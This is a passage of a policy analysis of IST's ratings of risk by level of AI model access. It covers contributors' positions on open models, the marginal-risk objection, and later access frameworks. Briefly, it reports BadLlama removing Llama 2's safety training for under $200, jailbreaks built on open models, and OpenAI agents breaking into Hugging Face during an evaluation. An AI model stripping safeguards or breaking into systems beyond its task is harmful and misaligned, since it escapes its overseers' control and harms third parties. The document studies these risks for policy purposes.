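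Together, the two lists name 16 people, so at least four of the 20 members mentioned to NIST do not appear in either. The later acknowledgments thank the named people for taking part in the meetings, whereas the 2023 acknowledgments left it unclear whether some had only reviewed a draft.

As in 2023, some members also influenced the reports through their own publications. The December report cites a paper co-written by Judge when it argues that the meaning of AI "safety" is ambiguous. The March report cites work by Ghosh on disclosing flaws in models and by Drukarch on independent review, in support of strategies on those subjects.

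### From "one member cautioned" to an agreed list

Kangeter gives the fullest account of what members thought. He reports that they "collectively recognized" the value of the upstream and downstream labels, found them useful for talking to policymakers, and liked their technical basis. He also reports that one unnamed member cautioned that both risks and their remedies can be upstream or downstream, and that people must not confuse the two. The other members seem to have accepted this, since Kangeter adds that they agreed the extra detail would help them design better safeguards. Brammer's report had not recorded even a small reservation about terminology like this one.

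Kangeter also describes the safeguards in his tables as the working group's recommendations. He kept the statement that members did not necessarily endorse everything, so the group may have recommended measures that some members disliked.

The compliance reports omit that statement and don't mention anonymous members. In December 2024, Tkeshelashvili and Saade wrote only that the closed-door discussions served to gather further insights. In March 2025, they made the stronger claim that the group met partly to "agree on the final list of risk mitigation strategies", which members had "co-created". Both reports mention two discussions and over 20 interviews. IST's letter to NIST describes a single study process behind both reports, so these may well be the same meetings and interviews, and adding them together could count them twice.

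The March wording is the strongest statement of agreement in any of the four reports, but it shows less agreement than it seems to. Agreeing to meet for that purpose is different from a recorded decision, and the report does not describe a vote or any strategy that members rejected. The list was also fairly easy to agree on. Organisations can choose from it according to their needs, so a member who disliked a strategy could leave it in with little consequence. Members would have found it much harder to agree on a rating of how dangerous open models are. The absence of the non-endorsement statement may only be an editorial change, and it doesn't prove that every member supported all 39 strategies.

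### The initiative's new name and recent work

IST originally called the project the AI Foundation Model Access Initiative and still used that name at the webinar of 17 June 2024. By December it was using AI Risk Reduction, which better fits the project's wider subject. One archived page, *AI Risk Reduction Initiative*, combines the new name with the old aim of studying "increased access", but the initiative's main page now refers to the risks and opportunities of foundation models in general.

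The McGovern foundation remained the main funder that IST acknowledged. In June 2024, Kangeter also thanked Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, for supporting IST's work on AI in cybersecurity. This does not mean that Google.org paid for the working group, and neither compliance report mentions it. But Google develops AI models and has a commercial interest in rules about access to them.

In March 2025, *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Renews Commitment to Supporting IST's AI Risk Reduction* (2025) announced a next phase on "taking humans out of the loop", with Tkeshelashvili leading a larger and more diverse group. Among IST's later publications, the closest match to this phase is *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which Tkeshelashvili, Ritika Verma and Steven Kelly published in February 2026. IST's *Q&A* (2026) with them describes loss of control as a model departing from its authorised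 limits so far that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the undesired outcome. This is narrower than Brammer's category, which also covered systems that people had deliberately allowed to act without oversight. The three propose watching for warning signs, and IST says on the report's page that it will continue monitoring and publish more on how to reduce the risk.

IST also held a closed-door workshop on AI agents in Washington, which it described in *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025). In April 2026 it published a white paper by Jennifer Tang and Tiffany Saadé, *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*. Both publications are close to the announced theme, but there is no clear evidence that either came from the working group.

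IST still listed the initiative as current work in October 2026, when Verman and Karlen (2026) reported on a separate IST survey of national security practitioners in *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*. The list also included a newer initiative on recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves). Brammer had counted recursive self-improvement under "human out of the loop".

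## Members' own views and events since the 2023 report

IST held its meetings in private, so the best public evidence of how much members disagreed is what they have written and said under their own names. These statements show that some of the named contributors differed sharply on whether governments should restrict open models, but not what anyone said in the meetings.

### Four contributors on open models

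David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta, took the strictest position. In *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (2023), published nine days before IST's report, he called for a pause on all new releases of "unsecured" models, his term for models whose weights anyone can download. Developers could resume releases once they met a list of safety requirements and once removing a model's safeguards was not much cheaper than training a similar model from scratch. The BadLlama researchers had just removed Llama 2's safety training for less than $200, so probably no open model at the time would have qualified.

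Harris gave nine reasons for treating these models as more dangerous. Several match the working group's reasoning, such as the developer's inability to monitor users or fix flaws after release. Another is that researchers had used open models to develop jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), some of which also worked on closed models. Releasing one model can thus make others less safe, which IST's matrix does not account for because it rates each model on its own.

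Some of his evidence was weaker. One of his students installed an uncensored version of Llama 2 on a laptop in 15 minutes and got "compelling, if not fully coherent" answers to questions about bombs and mass killing. This shows that people could easily get an unrestricted model, but not that its answers were more useful than a web search.

Harris had long taken part in the open-source movement, and he wrote that some unsecured models pose no threat. He wanted stricter rules for higher-risk models, open or closed, but his threshold for higher risk was low. A model would have qualified if it had at least 10 billion parameters or cost at least $100,000 to train, and one version of Llama 2 had 13 billion parameters.

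Elizabeth Seger was more favourable to openness. The paper she led in September 2023 concluded that open-sourcing had so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI, but that the risks might outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models expected soon. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, she called the choice between fully open and fully closed systems a "false dichotomy" and pointed to the many options in between. IST's scale starts from the same idea, so her public view is probably the closest of the four to the report's approach.

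Jeffrey Ladish's best-known contribution is the BadLlama experiment. He and his co-authors concluded that developers should consider the threat of fine-tuning when deciding whether to release weights, which is a much milder demand than a pause. In April 2024, Daniel Filan interviewed him for *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*. They discussed, among other topics, how the dangers of open language models compare with those of internet search, a comparison that is not in the matrix.

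Nathan Lambert, who worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI and has since left, is the most favourable to openness. He set out his position in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April 2026 post in his newsletter, Interconnects. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities, and some people feared that an open equivalent would follow. Lambert replied that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over them, because developers elsewhere would keep building them. He also thought far fewer people could run such a model than download it. By his rough estimate, it might need about a hundred high-end processors, at a cost of around $10,000 a day.

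But he welcomed the delay of 6 to 18 months before open developers reproduce what closed labs can do, because it gives people time to study new abilities. He also accepted that cyberattacks might prove to be a "red line" beyond which releasing a model becomes morally doubtful.

By July 2026 the delay between closed and open models looked shorter. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Lambert estimated the delay at perhaps three to five months in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. In April he had expected the best open models to fall behind. He still opposed heavy-handed regulation and thought that an open release of Mythos would by then have done relatively little harm, but he wrote that opening a model "truly alone at the frontier" would pose serious risks. The shorter delay matters because he relies on it as a "natural buffer", and no government or company can guarantee that every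 developer will preserve it.

Harris and Lambert disagree mainly about whether restrictions work, a disagreement that risk ratings cannot show. Harris compares open models to nuclear weapons and argues that keeping them in fewer hands helps even if a few states can build their own. Lambert thinks governments cannot effectively ban a digital product, especially for people who intend to misuse it.

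Harris, Seger and Lambert agree that the danger of a release depends on what the model can do, a factor the matrix leaves out. This is the basis of Harris's thresholds, Seger's category of highly capable models and Lambert's concern about the frontier.

### Press coverage and the marginal-risk objection

The report received little scrutiny in the press. Nihill summarised the risks and levels of access it describes and repeated its warning that developers cannot take back a fully open model, but quoted no outside critics. Mitchell covered it for cybersecurity specialists nine days after publication.

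A deeper objection comes from the debate about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. In February 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published a framework for assessing it. In the announcement from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they attributed much of the disagreement about open models to imprecise claims. Under their framework, an analyst first specifies a threat, then asks how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and finally states any uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

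The US government took a similar approach in July 2024, when NTIA published the report that President Biden had ordered. NTIA considered the marginal risks and benefits of open weights and found too little evidence either to justify restricting them at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and prepare to act if the risks grew.

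The objection applies to IST's matrix. Suppose a criminal uses an open model to write scam emails. If the criminal could have written them just as well by hand or with a hosted chatbot, releasing the model added little risk, however easily people can misuse it. The matrix does not distinguish this case from one in which the model enables an attack that the criminal could not have carried out before.

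It also leaves out the model's capability, which leads to some odd results. Brammer listed Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, as fully open, so it gets a "high" rating for malicious use. A far more capable model such as Kimi K3 would be rated one step lower if its developer let anyone download the weights but kept the training data private. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to capability, but a policymaker would learn very little from a single rating for all ten.

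### The reply available from the 2023 report

In the 2023 report, Brammer called the conclusions "preliminary" and asked whether readers of a technical paper could have learned the same things elsewhere. This question, which she calls "counterfactual possession", is a test of marginal risk. She added that a paper helps most in a "Goldilocks zone", among people who are skilled enough to apply its ideas but could not have discovered them independently.

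The same reasoning applies to weights. An open model would most help those who can run and alter it but could not train an equivalent or get one elsewhere. Harris was describing this group when he wrote that hundreds or even thousands of organised groups, such as criminal syndicates and smaller militaries, could not train models close to the best open ones. Brammer also came close to marginal reasoning in her row on the race to the bottom, where competitors must beat "the most powerful downloadable model of the day". By that logic, releasing a weaker model changes nothing. But she did not apply this reasoning to malicious use of downloadable models, where it matters most.

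Calling the conclusions preliminary is a fair defence against the charge of overconfidence. It is a weaker answer to the objection, because the matrix has no place for capability or existing tools, and more evidence would not change that.

Marginal risk is also an imperfect test. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks before releasing it, and concluded that it did not pose "substantially" greater danger than existing models. In its version of the article, the Centre for Future Generations objects that this standard is a "moving target" and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks, without comparable evaluations. If every developer compares its model only with the latest release, each increase in risk can look small while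 the total grows a lot. A rating on a fixed scale would avoid this problem if it accounted for capability.

### Later work on access

In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024), Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson wrote that early scales of model access improved on "open versus closed", but warned that they can imply that effects increase linearly with access or are the same in every domain. This criticism applies only partly to IST's matrix, because its ratings for bias, capability overhang and the race to the bottom all fall at some point as access increases. Their other criticism, that work on access relies on theoretical risks and benefits because data are scarce, applies more to the matrix.

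In *Beyond Release*, Irene Solaiman and colleagues divided the practical side of access into three questions:

- **Resourcing:** can people afford to run the model?
- **Technical usability:** do they have the skills and software to use it?
- **Utility:** does it do what they need, for example in their language?

Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model, on one's own hardware would require at least $256,000 of equipment, not including servers. A petty criminal may therefore find a hosted chatbot with a simple interface more accessible than a free downloadable model, even though the chatbot's developer can cut off access. The cost would do little to stop a government or a large criminal group, and others can reduce it by renting hardware. Smaller models trained to imitate larger ones can also run on a personal computer, a possibility Brammer had mentioned.

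*Beyond the Binary* focused more on the decision to release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel proposed tiers in which developers would open a model only after credible evidence showed that they could manage the risks. They also doubted that licences restrain users, citing allegations that Chinese military researchers had used Meta's open models despite an explicit prohibition. If the allegations are true, they support Brammer's view that developers lose much of their power to enforce rules once people can download a model.

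The closest successor to IST's exercise came from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) contains an "Access–Risk Matrix" covering six types of access and seven security risks, including model theft and accidental exposure. Its acknowledgements include Markus Anderljung, a contributor to IST's 2023 report, among the taskforce's participants. Its scope is narrower than IST's because it covers only closed models and only the access that developers give to outside evaluators.

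They were more open about their method than IST had been in 2023, reporting three workshops between October and December 2025, contributions from 39 experts, a round of peer review and funding from Google. Readers can judge the scale of the exercise but still cannot see how individual experts rated the risks.

Hurel and colleagues also warn that types of access that seem low-risk can enable more serious attacks. One of their examples is DeepSeek, which OpenAI said in 2025 might have used large numbers of automated queries to train its own models on the outputs of OpenAI's, a technique known as distillation. In the 2023 report, Brammer rated the risk of a race to the bottom as low for a query API, partly because competitors would need considerable resources to reverse-engineer the model. If DeepSeek did use distillation, ordinary API access helped a competitor more than that rating suggests,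 though how much is uncertain. Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little, if anything, to Kimi K3.

### Two judgements in the light of 2026

In 2024, the working group advised developers of open models to build in safeguards before release, partly by choosing training data responsibly. Leaving out dangerous material has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse because, as The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* explains, refusal training does not remove the dangerous knowledge from the model.

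Filtering the training data may do little to prevent cyberattacks, though. In April 2026, Lambert guessed that a model could learn most of the necessary skills by becoming extremely good at ordinary programming. A developer cannot remove programming data without ruining a coding model. Filtering may work better for subjects that depend on specialised knowledge, such as biological weapons.

A more direct test of the "low" rating for human out of the loop in closed models came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

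According to Spyglass' *How to Lose AI in 10 Days*, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released. The unreleased model belongs at Level 0 (fully closed), and GPT-5.6 Sol at about Level 2, because it was hosted and OpenAI kept its weights. OpenAI was running both in its own evaluation, so the incident did not depend on access given to outsiders. Brammer rated the risk as low at both levels.

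This is strong evidence against reading the "low" rating as a statement about how safe closed models are. Brammer wrote that no known study had identified such outcomes, but that is no longer true. She also wrote that this risk depends primarily on the developer's intended use and design choices, which suggests that the level of outside access was never the best measure of it. The low rating was based on the assumption that a responsible developer would keep control, but in this case the developer's safeguards failed.

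Brammer's rating for malicious use has a similar gap. She rated the risk as low for fully closed models because outsiders would struggle to build or copy one, but she did not consider misuse by the developer or its government. In its July 2026 position on open weights, Anthropic suggested that the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells closed models and competes with Chinese developers, but the example is a fair challenge to the rating.

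Supporters of open models drew a broader lesson from the break-in. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) contrasted it with the announcement of Kimi K3 five days before OpenAI disclosed it. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July, organised by Microsoft and signed by 235 companies, argued that relying only on closed models is "not inherently safe". The incident supports that claim, but it does not show that open models are equally safe. OpenAI could investigate its agents and shut them down. If someone had been running equally capable agents from downloaded weights, the model's developer could have done neither. The group may therefore be right to rate this risk higher for open models than for closed ones, even though its rating for closed models was too low for the systems of 2026.
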